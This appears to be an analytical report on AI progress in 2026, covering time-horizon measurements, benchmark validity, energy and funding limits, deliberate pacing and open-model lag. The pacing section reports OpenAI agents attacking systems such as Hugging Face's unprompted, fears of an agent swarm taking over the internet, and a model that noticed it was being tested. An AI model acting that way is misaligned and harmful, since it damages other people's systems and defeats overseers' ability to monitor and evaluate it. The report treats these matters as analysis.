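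The difficulty of a tenfold increase in task length also depends on the starting length. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 models without assuming that difficulty rises evenly with the logarithm of the time humans take. Between about two and 30 minutes, longer tasks were hardly more difficult for the models. Going from three minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. A rapid series of doublings in time horizon between two and 30 minutes may have required little real improvement, while later doublings would have required more.

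Some claims about the pace depend only on the order of the models, so they hold whatever the scale. Newer models still beat older ones, which shows that progress has not stopped. On FrontierMath, for example, scores rose from 2% to 94% as newer models solved problems that older ones could not. Claims about how long a follower takes to match a leader's earlier score also hold, because they compare two dates on the same test.

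METR's doubling times also hold up if read literally. People who disagree about what capability means can still agree that models now complete tasks that take people hours, while earlier models managed only tasks that take minutes. This does not mean that a model with twice the horizon is twice as capable, or that horizons are as long in other kinds of work.

Claims that AI in general is improving two or three times as fast as before are much weaker. They compare distances at different points on a scale, and Lewis says nobody has measured those distances. Epoch AI's result is still good evidence that the named indices sped up, and it helps predict their next values. The 1.9-fold acceleration at Anthropic has the same weakness, though Lewis's explanation for 2024 would apply to it only if the mix of tests had changed again in late 2025.

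The objection applies equally to claims of a slowdown. If the ECI began to rise more slowly next year, the models might be improving less, or the newest benchmarks might cover a wider range of difficulty. A better check would be to give old and new models the same wide-ranging test, with questions that neither group finds all easy or all impossible. If Lewis is right, the acceleration of 2024 should mostly disappear on such a test, even in mathematics and coding. If Epoch AI is right, it should remain in those subjects and be weaker in work that developers have not trained their models for.

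## Do gains on tests carry over to real work?

Much work comes without clear instructions or a scoring rule, so gains on tests may not carry over to it. In the autumn of 2026, OpenAI and Google published figures on how well their agents (models that use tools to do multi-step jobs) do the work that the companies' own employees give them. The technology writer Ramez Naam compared these figures with benchmark trends and concluded that the trends are badly misleading.

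### Naam's comparison

Because METR's tasks can no longer measure the best models reliably, Naam used estimates of time horizons based on models' scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index. At 80% success, the estimated horizons were 33 times as long as the one OpenAI reported from internal use and 41 times as long as Google's. The *AI 2027* scenario overshot by more, with ratios of 111 and 114.

These ratios compare each company's figure with an extrapolation for the same models. Naam also compared both companies' figures with the reconstruction's estimate for the whole frontier as of 1 September, which is 26.7 hours. That is 133 times OpenAI's figure and 177 times Google's, so the internal horizons are about 12 minutes for OpenAI and 9 minutes for Google. If he used the same internal figures in both comparisons, the extrapolations for the companies' own models would be a little over six hours,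 so matching the models reduces the 26.7 hours by about three quarters.

OpenAI's data come from OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), published on 18 November. The company sorted jobs by how long it estimated a person would need and then estimated how many of them agents completed without human intervention. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives the results for two lengths of job. The lower half of this table adds the horizons they imply, from a curve like METR's drawn through the two results for each month:

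| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Success on jobs of 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| Success on jobs of 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% |
| Implied horizon at 50% success | about 50 minutes | about 2 hours 15 minutes |
| Implied horizon at 80% success | about 13 minutes | about 16 minutes |

The implied horizons are rough estimates, because a curve with two unknowns will always fit two points, and the 80% figures lie far outside the range of the data. Still, the estimate of 16 minutes is close to Naam's 12 minutes.

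Naam says that OpenAI's 80% horizon grew far more slowly from June to October than the forecasts predicted, and the table supports this. But the 50% horizon grew 2.6-fold in seven months, doubling about every five months. That is almost as fast as METR's 131-day doubling time for models released since 2023, though slower than the 89-day doubling time for models released since 2024.

The success rate that matters depends on how easily someone can check the result. Suppose a researcher gives an agent a three-hour job and needs ten minutes to check the result. Each attempt would save about 31 minutes on average at March's success rate and 73 minutes at October's. The agent became more than twice as useful for that job, although its 80% horizon hardly changed. For work that nobody checks, even an 80% success rate is too low, and Naam's measure is closer to what an employer needs to know.

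### Is the comparison like for like?

METR and OpenAI count success differently. On most of METR's tasks, a program checks the final result. OpenAI counts a job as a success only if the agent finished it without human intervention, so a job that needed a single correction presumably counts as a failure.

Real jobs also differ from test tasks. An employee may ask for something impossible, or forget to give the agent access to a file. If 15% of jobs failed for such reasons, the agent would have to succeed at 94% of the others to reach 80% overall. If more than 20% were impossible, it couldn't reach 80% at any job length, so it would have no 80% horizon. Critics have put this objection to Naam. Such failures would explain why OpenAI's success rates fall so slowly as jobs get longer, from 46% to 35% when the length doubles.

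Benchmark scores can also overstate how well agents do real work. METR's *Notes* include a March 2026 study of SWE-bench Verified, a test in which agents fix faults in real software projects. It found that the projects' maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the fixes that passed the automatic tests. METR warns that the agents had no human feedback, which might have helped them do better. But if people rejected half of an agent's passing work on tasks of every length, its success rate could never exceed 50%, however high its benchmark score. Nathan Witkin had already criticised METR's tasks as unrealistic, and argues in *Against the METR graph* that their design isn't good enough to justify the chart's influence.

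The human times may not be comparable either. METR's estimates assume a newcomer does the work. If OpenAI's assume one of its own researchers, a job it lists as four hours could be much longer on METR's scale, which would shrink the gap.

The kind of work also makes a bigger difference than its length. Between 1 August and 18 October, OpenAI's agents succeeded at 79% of jobs that involved watching training runs for problems, but only 25% of those that involved writing code for running and serving models. A single horizon averages over these kinds of work, so it changes whenever employees give agents a different mix of jobs. OpenAI cautioned that its researchers may have changed what they delegate. People tend to hand over harder work as they come to trust an agent, which would make the improvement look smaller than it was. The researchers might also have learned which jobs to keep for themselves,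 which would make it look larger.

Naam is therefore right that a benchmark horizon of many hours does not mean a company can leave an agent to do hours of research unsupervised. His figures of 33 and 41 are less useful as estimates of how much benchmarks overstate performance on real work, because small differences in what counts as success can change an 80% horizon a lot.

The companies describe their own agents in mixed terms. In September, OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (2026) announced that the company had built an "automated research intern" that can carry out well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. That is compatible with an 80% horizon of minutes if the system succeeds at long tasks only some of the time. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) quotes OpenAI as saying in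 November that "humans are still central to AI development". Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) likewise finds that AI has automated some parts of AI research, with people still involved.

Evidence from outside the companies is mostly anecdotal. The day after Google introduced Gemini 4 with impressive scores, Schoon (2026) relayed a report that the model did poorly in real use (*Google stands by Gemini 4 performance as some claim it 'struggles'*). Google disputed the report.

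### Work that calls for judgement

Some of the gap may come from work that no program can score. In METR's November update, Kinniment and colleagues included tasks of this kind that matter for AI research. In one, models designed new tests of AI systems, and METR's researchers scored the designs. Newsroom America, summarising MIT Technology Review, reports that the staff found none of the AI-designed tests useful. In another task, models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

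The designs had nevertheless improved. METR rated those of recent models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar", compared with "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. Presumably a design can clear the bar without being one that METR's own staff would want to use. A count of useful designs would have been zero in both years, so it would not have shown the improvement.

It is hard to say how fast this improvement is, because two verbal grades a year apart aren't enough to calculate a rate, and the staff of one organisation may have particular tastes in tests. METR's Matt Putz expects trends on such tasks to remain hard to establish. The computer scientist Sayash Kapoor was not surprised that models fall short on open-ended tasks, and welcomed the new tests. The results support Epoch AI's caution that the recent acceleration may be weaker where answers are hard to check.

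### Discoveries

AI has solved mathematical problems that nobody had solved before, so it could not have memorised the answers. This is evidence that its high test scores don't come only from practising on similar questions. Between 2000, when the Clay Mathematics Institute announced its seven Millennium Prize problems, and August 2026, mathematicians solved one of them, the Poincaré conjecture. AI then solved the Navier–Stokes problem in September and proved the Riemann hypothesis in November.

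Famous successes do not show whether discovery as a whole has sped up, since people announce the successes and forget the failures. METR's Tom Cunningham and Nate Rush looked for changes in the overall rate in METR's *Q: How much has discovery accelerated?* (2026), published in August. They collected public records in computer security, mathematics and optimisation (making a program or method more efficient) and checked whether the trends became steeper around January 2026. These are some of the records:

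| Record | Before 2026 | In 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Vulnerabilities in cURL, a data-transfer tool | 9 in 2025 | 36 by 24 June |
| Vulnerabilities in OpenSSL, an encryption library | 6 in 2025 | 39 by 5 August |
| Vulnerabilities in the Firefox browser | 210 in 2025 | 342 by 4 August |
| New combinatorics papers on the preprint server arXiv | 368 a month in 2025 | 743 in July |
| Playing strength of the chess program Stockfish | About 50 rating points a year since 2013 | No acceleration |

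Security showed the sharpest change. For OpenSSL, METR could confirm that AI had found 18 of the 39 vulnerabilities. Only 11% of the Firefox reports mentioned AI, so the cause of that rise is less clear. The danger also may not have grown as fast as the number of reports. In the first half of 2026, the number of disclosed vulnerabilities grew by 45% over the previous six months, while the number that attackers were known to have used grew by 10%. This gap may narrow, because attacks often come months or years after disclosure.

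METR thought mathematics had probably accelerated, but it was hard to prove. A paper can be short, wrong or unimportant, so doubling the number of papers doesn't double the number of discoveries. *Where is the acceleration of science?* (Brand, 2026) looked at papers on arXiv in June and found no increase in figures, tables or theorems per paper, and errors in theorems had not become rarer since 2022. METR also counted solutions to problems that mathematicians had listed before AI could help. By August 2026, AI had helped to settle three that year, including the Jacobian conjecture from Stephen Smale's 1998 list. METR called this weak evidence of acceleration. The two Millennium Prize solutions since then make the evidence considerably stronger.

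METR followed seven optimisation records and found no clear acceleration in any of them. One came from a contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible, in which AI's five contributions made up a fairly small share of the progress. Another was the speed of Gurobi, a commercial program for planning and scheduling problems, which improved by 13.1% in 2024 and 0.6% in 2025. The lack of acceleration is more puzzling here because AI is usually thought to do well on tasks whose results a program can check automatically, as it can with these.

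METR offers several explanations for the unevenness. People have spent heavily on finding vulnerabilities, and Anthropic alone promised up to $100 million of free model use for finding and fixing them. AI companies may be keeping improvements to their own training methods secret, or some problems may suit language models better for reasons nobody understands yet. AI agents collected and analysed the data, and METR warns that mistakes probably remain. But the unevenness is large enough to be evidence against a single rate of progress in AI's usefulness.

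### Productivity

There is less evidence of gains in the wider economy. The economist Jason Furman estimated in *The AI Boom's Two Engines* (November 2026) that building data centres had so far raised US GDP by about 0.3%, or about 0.6% including the effect of the stock market boom. This increase came mostly from spending on AI. Furman called the signs that AI had made workers more productive "debatable and not large".

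Controlled experiments measure that effect more directly. In early 2025, METR had 16 experienced programmers do 246 tasks on open-source projects they knew well, and chose at random which tasks they could use AI for. The programmers took 19% longer with AI, although they believed it had made them about 20% faster. In early results from a follow-up, published in February 2026, programmers from the first experiment took 18% less time with AI, with a confidence interval from 38% less to 9% more. New recruits took 4% less time.

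METR thought the follow-up probably understated the benefit. Many programmers no longer wanted to work without AI, so some declined to take part and others withheld the tasks where they expected it to help most. As useful tools spread, it becomes harder to find people who will give them up for an experiment. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) mentions automated analysis of agents' transcripts as another method. All these results predate most 2026 models, so they are weak evidence of how useful AI is now, though they do suggest that its usefulness rose during 2025.

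### Slow adoption or a real plateau?

Even rapid improvement in AI can have a small effect on the economy at first. Suppose AI halves the time needed for a fifth of all work, but only a tenth of workers use it. Total working time falls by 1%. A much better model that saves three quarters of the time would raise the saving to 1.5%, a change that statisticians could easily miss among everything else that affects productivity in a year.

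The parts of a job that AI doesn't do can also limit how much a better model helps. Say a change to a company's software takes ten hours, four to write the code and six for people to agree on the change, review it and test it. A model that writes the code in one hour cuts the total to seven. A model ten times faster than that cuts it only to 6.1. Managers who measured total time would be right to see a plateau in usefulness, until they reorganised the other six hours of work or let AI do some of it.

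A researcher could distinguish slow adoption from a real plateau by holding adoption constant. The same people would do similar jobs with last year's model and this year's, without knowing which they had, and the researcher would compare the finished work. If the newer model makes no difference, AI's usefulness for those jobs has levelled off. If it makes a large difference while national statistics stay flat, slow adoption is probably the reason. A researcher could also follow the people who use AI most. They have already learned the tools and rearranged their work, so they should notice a plateau early.

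Most of the evidence from OpenAI's researchers points away from a plateau. Their agents' success on jobs of two to four hours doubled in seven months. In October, the median researcher used agents worth $2,400 a day at list prices, 62% more than in September. In answer to a hypothetical survey question, the median researcher would have given up 30% of the team's compute or 40% of its staff to keep the best coding agents. But the researchers do not pay list prices themselves, and they may be unusually enthusiastic about a product that their company sells.

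*Grendel1209's Shortform* (2026) points out that agent use at OpenAI rose roughly tenfold after July and lines of code per person also climbed steeply, while the number of experiments per researcher almost levelled off. If agents were making researchers several times as productive, one might expect many more experiments. But experiments also need processors, and a shortage of those would limit the number of experiments however good the agents became. Better agents might still help researchers choose more informative experiments, which would not show up in the count.

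## What could slow progress from here?

AI has improved because developers used several times more compute each year and kept finding better methods. Electricity, chips, money, training text or new ideas could run short. Developers could also choose to slow down, and in November 2026 Anthropic said it had begun doing so.

### Electricity and chips

Five times as much compute requires more chips, along with memory, a building and a power supply for them. If one of these arrives late, the others sit idle. *The IEA Weighs in*, a newsletter article on research by the International Energy Agency (IEA), reports waits of one to two years for high-end memory, two to three years for transformers (the grid equipment that changes voltage) and five years for gas turbines. Manufacturers are cautious about adding much capacity soon. Epoch AI found in 2025 that a developer can build a gigawatt-scale data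 centre in two years or less, so the building is often not the slowest part.

In its November 2026 World Energy Outlook, the IEA projected that the world's data centres would use 1,000 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2030, about double the 485 they used in 2025. AI facilities account for about three quarters of the increase. Growth is limited by slow grid connections and shortages of power equipment, memory and chip packaging (the step that joins processors and memory into one unit), according to Asianet Newsable's *IEA Sees $4 Trillion In Data Center-Related Investment By 2030* (2026). Planned projects in Texas, Northern Virginia, Denmark and Finland far exceed what the grids there can now support. Kauf (2026) explained in *Key questions on energy and AI* that such bottlenecks had kept the agency's outlook for 2030, as of June, almost unchanged from 2025 despite the investment boom.

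These shortages already limit growth. The IEA's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* reports that AI-focused data centres used 50% more electricity in 2025 than the year before. The agency expects their use to triple between 2025 and 2030, which is only about 25% a year. Epoch AI estimates that chips become about 40% more energy-efficient each year. At those rates, the world's total AI computing would grow by about 75% a year, or about ninefold over four years. A training run that grew fivefold a year would become 625 times larger in the same period. A developer can keep that up only briefly, by giving its largest run a bigger share of its compute.

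The IEA's projection may be too low. The agency's satellite tracking shows that the capacity of the most advanced AI data centres more than tripled in 18 months. The agency says demand could exceed its projections after 2030 if investment relieves the bottlenecks. It expects the memory shortage to last until at least the end of 2027.

Developers are trying to avoid the wait for the grid by generating power on site, mostly from gas. But an AI data centre's power use swings so abruptly that the IEA thinks they need to install 30% to 70% more generating capacity than the site uses, and turbines are scarce. Data centre operators have also signed conditional agreements for 45 gigawatts of small nuclear reactors, up from 25 at the end of 2024, according to the IEA's *Data centre electricity use surged in 2025*. Flexible connections may help sooner. The grid operator connects a data centre earlier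 if it agrees to draw less power when the grid is under strain. More than 2,500 gigawatts of projects of all kinds are stuck in connection queues worldwide. The IEA's *Global electricity demand is set to grow strongly to 2030* estimates that flexible connections and better grid technology could let up to 1,600 gigawatts of them connect in the near term.

### Money

Long waits also make investment riskier. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* (2025) offers a rule of thumb that each tenfold increase in compute adds about a year to the time between starting a project and using it. A company then has to order its next data centre before it knows whether the last one paid off.

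Amazon plans about $220 billion of capital spending in 2026, Alphabet up to $205 billion, Microsoft about $170 billion and Meta up to $145 billion, according to Fortune's *Fears over $828 billion AI capex spending spree* (2026). That is up to $740 billion in total, about 80% more than the four companies spent in 2025. Two more years of growth at that rate would take the total to about $2.4 trillion in 2028.

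The IEA says data centre investment has outgrown what companies can fund from their own balance sheets, so its pace now depends on how confident lenders and shareholders are. The Next Web's *Big Tech has now committed more than $3 trillion to the AI build-out* (2026) reports that the boom has pushed Alphabet and Meta into negative free cash flow, meaning they spend more on operations and investment than they take in.

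If companies write off their equipment over five years, $740 billion of spending adds about $150 billion a year to their costs, before electricity and staff. OpenAI and Anthropic together had annualised revenue of $100 billion in July 2026. AI revenue doesn't have to cover all of this cost, because the cloud companies also use the equipment for advertising, search and ordinary cloud services. But they will buy more equipment next year, so AI revenue has to keep growing very fast to justify the spending.

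If revenue disappointed, lenders would want higher interest and cloud companies would cut their new orders, though nobody can confidently predict when this might happen. Compute would probably still grow for a year or two, because the companies would finish most of the sites already under construction. But developers would also have a reason to move chips from research to paying customers, which could slow progress sooner.

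For now, investors are willing to pay. Anthropic raised $81 billion in November in the largest initial public offering on record (Ortutay, 2026, *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*). That would cover about a ninth of what the four cloud companies plan to spend in 2026.

### Text

Under the scaling rule from DeepMind's Chinchilla work, a bigger training run needs more text as well as a bigger model. Villalobos and colleagues at Epoch AI estimated in *Will we run out of data?* (2022, revised 2024) that the stock of public human writing is about 300 trillion tokens, after adjusting for quality and for how often a developer can usefully repeat the same text. The 90% interval is 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion. They expected developers to be using all of it between 2026 and 2032.

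One can check that date with the rule of 20 tokens per parameter. A model trained on 300 trillion tokens would have 15 trillion parameters, and training it would take about 2.7 × 10^28 FLOP (six times the parameters times the tokens). That is 54 times the largest known run as of mid-2026. If the largest run grew fivefold a year from that point, it would reach this size around the end of 2028. Developers often train smaller models on more text than the rule suggests, because small models are cheaper to serve. This would bring the date forward, while slower growth in compute would delay it.

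The 2022 version of the study expected high-quality text to run out before 2026. The researchers later revised that date, partly because developers had learned to filter ordinary web pages well and partly because training on repeated text works better than expected. Muennighoff and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models*, found that training on the same text up to four times was almost as good as using new text each time.

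Developers can also have models write training data. The best-known warning against this is *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov et al., 2024), in which each generation of models learned from the previous generation's output and gradually lost the rarer kinds of text. *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (Gerstgrasser et al., 2024) found that models did not collapse when synthetic text was added to the original human text. Developers' practice is closer to the second experiment, and they can also discard bad output, for example by running generated code to check it. Reinforcement learning needs problems and a way to score answers more than it needs new prose.

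A shortage of text is therefore more likely to raise the cost of pretraining than to stop it. The recent fall in OpenAI's pretraining loss also suggests that a shortage is not yet limiting pretraining, though OpenAI has not said what text it used. Some developers also have private data.

### Research

New methods may become harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones. This has happened in other fields. Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020) calculated in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* that doubling the density of computer chips had come to require more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. Chips kept improving at about the same rate for decades because the industry kept hiring more researchers.

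Suppose better methods halve the compute needed for a given result every eight months, and each halving takes 50% more research effort than the one before. The 50% is invented, because nobody has measured this well for frontier AI. Research effort would then have to grow by about 84% a year to keep up the pace. OpenAI's spending on compute roughly tripled in 2026, which would be more than enough, but if a company's research budget grew by only 30% a year, each halving would take longer than the last.

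There is no good estimate of when a shortage of ideas would slow progress, and the people closest to the work expect faster progress instead. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) reports that Pachocki thinks a burst of breakthroughs in training methods could come as early as 2027, with AI contributing to them. AI that does research is the obvious way to overcome a shortage of ideas, since developers can run more copies of it much faster than they can hire people. But the copies and their experiments both need compute, so a shortage of chips would slow the search for methods too.

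### If compute grew half as fast

How much a shortage of compute would slow AI depends on how much of its progress comes from better methods. Training compute has grown about fivefold a year. If better methods also halve the compute needed for a given level of performance every eight months, they contribute another factor of 2.8 a year, and "effective compute" grows about 14-fold a year.

Now let compute double every ten months instead, so that it grows by a factor of 2.2 a year, while methods improve as before. Effective compute then grows 6.3-fold. Scaling laws give roughly equal gains for equal multiples of compute, so it makes sense to compare logarithms:

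ln 6.3 / ln 14 ≈ 0.70

Yearly progress falls by about 30%, although the growth rate of compute has halved. Here are some other cases:

| | Compute, growth per year | Methods, growth per year | Effective compute | Progress compared with now |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Now | 5× | 2.8× | 14× | 100% |
| Compute grows half as fast | 2.2× | 2.8× | 6.3× | 70% |
| Both grow half as fast | 2.2× | 1.7× | 3.8× | 50% |
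| Compute stops growing | 1× | 2.8× | 2.8× | 39% |

In the second case, a year would bring as much progress as about eight and a half months bring now. That would be a plateau if the word means a lasting fall in the rate of progress, but models would still improve quickly. Under the 2020 scaling law, loss would fall by about 9% a year instead of 12%.

The size of the drop depends on the eight-month estimate, which is uncertain. Progress would fall by 14% if the true figure were 2 months and by 40% if it were 22 months, the two ends of the published 90% interval. If Kaplan is right that methods have contributed more than compute, the drop is likely to be smaller. But researchers need compute to test methods, so the third row may be closer to the truth than the second.

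### Deliberate pacing

Developers may also slow frontier development on purpose so that safety work can keep up, which is known as pacing. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) reports that in late July 2026, over 1,000 employees of frontier developers signed an open letter asking the US government to support an international effort to build the tools for pacing.

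Dario Amodei took up the idea in September in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), where he gave two reasons. The first was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors. The second was that a swarm of OpenAI agents had attacked computer systems without being asked to, including those of the AI company Hugging Face. Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over much of the internet. He thought that an extra year or two, well used, could greatly reduce the danger.

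His plan has three steps. First, each company gives outside evaluators the same access as employees, so they can check whether it keeps its commitments. Companies in democracies then agree on safety standards and on limits on the rate of progress, with help from governments because some of these agreements are legally difficult. Finally, democratic governments try to reach an understanding with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed to the first step alone.

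Sam Altman and Elon Musk responded favourably. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agreed that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous, but doubted that the industry should regulate itself. He pointed out that Amodei's company was winning the race it proposed to slow. A slowdown that kept companies in their current order would benefit the leader, though this does not make Amodei's reasons wrong.

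On 29 September, President Trump and six companies (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that the one-page pact asks companies to accept four layers of checks, including outside evaluators and supervision by an independent board, and refers vaguely to future laws. Trump called it "morally binding". Amodei called it only a start, while Trump's adviser David Sacks treated the matter as settled. Basu sums up the terms as pressing ahead and self-policing, so the accord is better evidence that the companies accept inspection than that they will slow down.

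Anthropic then acted alone, delaying pretraining of its next frontier model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve the company's security and the model's alignment. Amodei (2026) disclosed the delay in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* and said no incident had prompted it. Rojas (2026), in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*, adds that the company is moving more than 100 technical staff to safety and security work, and that the delay may grow if their progress disappoints. Amodei rejected a full pause but proposed a law with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, speed limits on AI that improves itself, and pacing. Anthropic will also wait 14 days before it uses a new frontier model for capabilities research, and Amodei wants the law to require a wait of at least 60 days.

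A six-week delay is long for rivals that Amodei says are rarely more than a few months apart, but it removes only a small part of a year's progress. Anthropic's capability index rose by about 2.4 points a month between Fable 5 and Fable 5.1, so six weeks at that pace equals about 3.3 points. The actual loss should be lower, because smaller-scale research continues and Amodei expects it to make up some of the delay.

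### A common limit on loss

A pacing agreement needs some way to measure each company's progress. Pachocki proposed using pretraining loss when he published OpenAI's curve. Developers would set common limits, "based on perplexity and other measurements", and would not cross one until their ability to understand and monitor AI had reached a concrete milestone. Loss sums up broad ability in one number, does not saturate as benchmarks do, and is available before reinforcement learning begins. Altman suggested that common limits would further the aims of the White House accord.

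*Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) lists four difficulties with limiting loss that Pachocki admitted. Losses are hard to compare between companies, a model's loss does not show what dangerous things it can do, loss does not measure progress outside pretraining, and nobody knows how low it can go. Larsen, Lifland and Westover, who work at the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, think a limit on loss would be good but other ways of pacing progress would be better.

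Kaplan raised three objections, which 机器之心 details. One is that loss does not account for reinforcement learning. A limit set between the losses of GPT-4.5 and o3 would have blocked GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, the more capable model. This is a serious problem for a limit based only on loss, but less serious for Pachocki's proposal, which includes other measurements.

Kaplan also thinks a limit would distort the measure, because a developer could raise its model's loss on purpose without losing customers. To lower a capability score, it would have to sell a worse product or lie, which auditors are more likely to catch.

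Kaplan's remaining objection is that developers who could not improve pretraining would put more effort into reinforcement learning, which he considers riskier because of flaws in its scoring. He compared four Claude models that had the same later training and found that those with better pretraining behaved better. On an automated test for misaligned behaviour, where lower scores are better, the results were 3.19 for Haiku 5.5, the smallest model, 3.10 for Sonnet 5.5, 2.79 for Opus 5.5 and 2.67 for Fable 5.2. Kaplan calls this result preliminary, and Fable 5.2 was also the most likely to notice that it was being tested, which may have improved its score.

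OpenAI worries that as loss falls, models can do more tasks without writing out their reasoning, which leaves people less to monitor. Kaplan accepts this but expects the models that do the monitoring to improve as well. Anthropic would keep loss as an early warning and add capability scores measured after training, tests of whether models can evade monitoring, and measures of how much AI speeds up AI research.

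Limits on the compute of a single training run would work even less well. California's and New York's frontier AI laws, SB 53 and the RAISE Act, use a threshold of 10^26 FLOP, and most of the Claude models released in 2026 fell below it. Since June, Anthropic has asked for a threshold of 10^25 FLOP.

### Telling pacing from a plateau

People outside a company mostly see what it releases. In August 2026 the technology writer M.G. Siegler thought the frontier seemed "sort of paused". In *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?* (2026), he considered whether developers were afraid of their own models, cutting spending before selling shares, or short of compute. OpenAI said it was pacing itself. By November, OpenAI and Anthropic had both released stronger models, so the lull was not a lasting plateau.

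A chart of released models doesn't show which of these explanations is correct. Fable 5.2, Anthropic's best released model, scores 179.4 on the company's index, but an unreleased model from November scores 186.3. If Anthropic held that model back for a year and released nothing better than Fable 5.2, the chart would show no progress even though the research had advanced. The delay in pretraining will also take time to affect releases. A large run takes three or four months, and reinforcement learning and safety tests come after it, so any gap in releases would probably appear around the middle of 2027, when observers might wrongly attribute it to the scaling laws.

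Observers could also make the opposite mistake, because a company whose research had stalled could say that it was pacing itself, which sounds better to investors. In a discussion of *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), one commenter asked whether Anthropic had simply finished one round of pretraining and would have spent those weeks on later training anyway. Embedded evaluators could check whether a company had actually chosen to slow down.

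Progress could slow because of a technical plateau, in which developers keep spending compute on capabilities but gain less from it. It could also slow through pacing, in which developers agree to spend less compute on capabilities, though they would still learn as much from each experiment. Rivals outside the agreement would keep improving. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) proposes that companies publish how they divide their compute. In its illustration, capabilities research takes 66% of a company's compute without pacing and 20% with it. The paper warns that companies could disguise capabilities research as other work, but estimates that thorough auditing could keep the error to about 6%.

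## How long does a lead in capability last?

How much a developer gives up by slowing down depends on how far behind its rivals are. Researchers usually measure this gap as the catch-up lag, the time between when a capability first appears in a leading model and when it appears in a follower's. Most estimates compare the best open-weight models with the best closed ones. Estimates for 2026 range from less than two months to about ten months, mainly because researchers measure the lag differently and test different skills.

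### Counting the months

For a given score on some test, the calculation is a subtraction:

lag = date a follower first reached the score − date a leader first reached it

Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, applied this to the Progress Index of Artificial Analysis, an independent testing company. Moonshot AI, a Chinese developer, published the weights of its model Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November 2026. Claude Fable 5.1, the first public closed model to reach the same score, had come out 64 days earlier. By 3 December nobody had published a better open model, so the lag had grown to 93 days. A lag like this grows by a day each day and drops when the follower releases a better model. An estimate made just after such a release will therefore be lower than the average.

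The length of the lag also depends on which release date is used. *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Willison, 2026) describes trying the model on 23 October, when Moonshot was already selling access to it. Using that date, the lag was only 52 days.

Two models rarely have the same score, so researchers also have to decide which leader to compare a follower with. The pseudonymous analyst scaling01 (2026), in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, placed Moonshot's earlier Kimi K3 between two OpenAI models on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). K3 was 5.3 months behind the weaker model and 4.4 months behind the stronger one. Fitting a trend line to each country's best models and comparing the lines gave a gap of 6.1 months.

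These lags are all historical. Forecasting how long a follower will take to reach today's best score is harder. In July, scaling01 estimated that Moonshot would match Claude Mythos Preview about 8.6 months after Anthropic announced it on 7 April, with a 90% interval of 7.1 to 10.6 months. Moonshot was probably faster. Kimi K3.1 Pro matched Fable 5.1 on Raschka's index, and Fable 5.1 scores about five points higher on the ECI than scaling01's estimate for Mythos Preview. If Kimi K3.1 Pro ranks similarly on the ECI, Moonshot took about six and a half months.

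### Why a constant lag can hide a growing gap

When frontier models improve faster, a lead of the same number of months is a larger gap in capability. Anthropic's internal index, the AECI, rose by about 1.3 points a month between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 3.7 Sonnet, and by about 1.7 points a month between Fable 5 (released 9 June 2026) and Fable 5.1 (released 1 September). A follower four months behind would have trailed the leader by about 5 points at the earlier pace and almost 7 at the later one.

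With time horizons, the lag translates into a ratio:

leader's horizon / follower's horizon = 2^(lag / leader's doubling time)

Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) estimates from METR's data that open models lag closed ones by 4.4 months, and that the time horizon of closed models, meaning the length of task they can complete half the time, doubles every 5.5 months. The best closed model's horizon is then 1.74 times the best open model's, so when the closed model's is 12 hours, the open model's is about seven. If closed horizons doubled every 89 days instead, as METR found for models released since 2024, the same lag would leave the open model at about four hours.

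A company choosing a model for difficult work cares about the gap in capability, while a government preparing for a dangerous capability to become freely available cares about how many months it has. Faster progress does not change that time if the lag stays the same.

### Reconciling the 2026 estimates

Epoch AI's *Open models lag closed models by 4 months* (May 2026) covers general capability. For hacking skills, Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, used a cybersecurity version of the ECI, while AISI, the UK's AI Security Institute, ran its own tests. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* includes a result on furniture assembly, a test of visual and spatial reasoning. *How far behind are open models?* compares scores on 17 benchmarks, eight of them private, meaning that the public cannot see the questions. Together with Mozilla's and Raschka's figures, the estimates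 for the best open-weight models are:

| What was measured | When | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| General capability, ECI | January to May 2026 | 4 months on average |
| Length of software tasks, METR's data | September 2026 | 4.4 months |
| General capability, Progress Index | 3 December 2026 | 3 months |
| The same, best American open model | 3 December 2026 | 6 months |
| Hacking, AISI's tests | July 2026 | 4 to 7 months |
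| Hacking, cyber ECI | October 2026 | 6 to 7 months |
| Furniture assembly | September 2026 | about 7 months |
| Public benchmarks | 2026 | 4 to 6 months |
| Private benchmarks | 2026 | 8 to 10 months |

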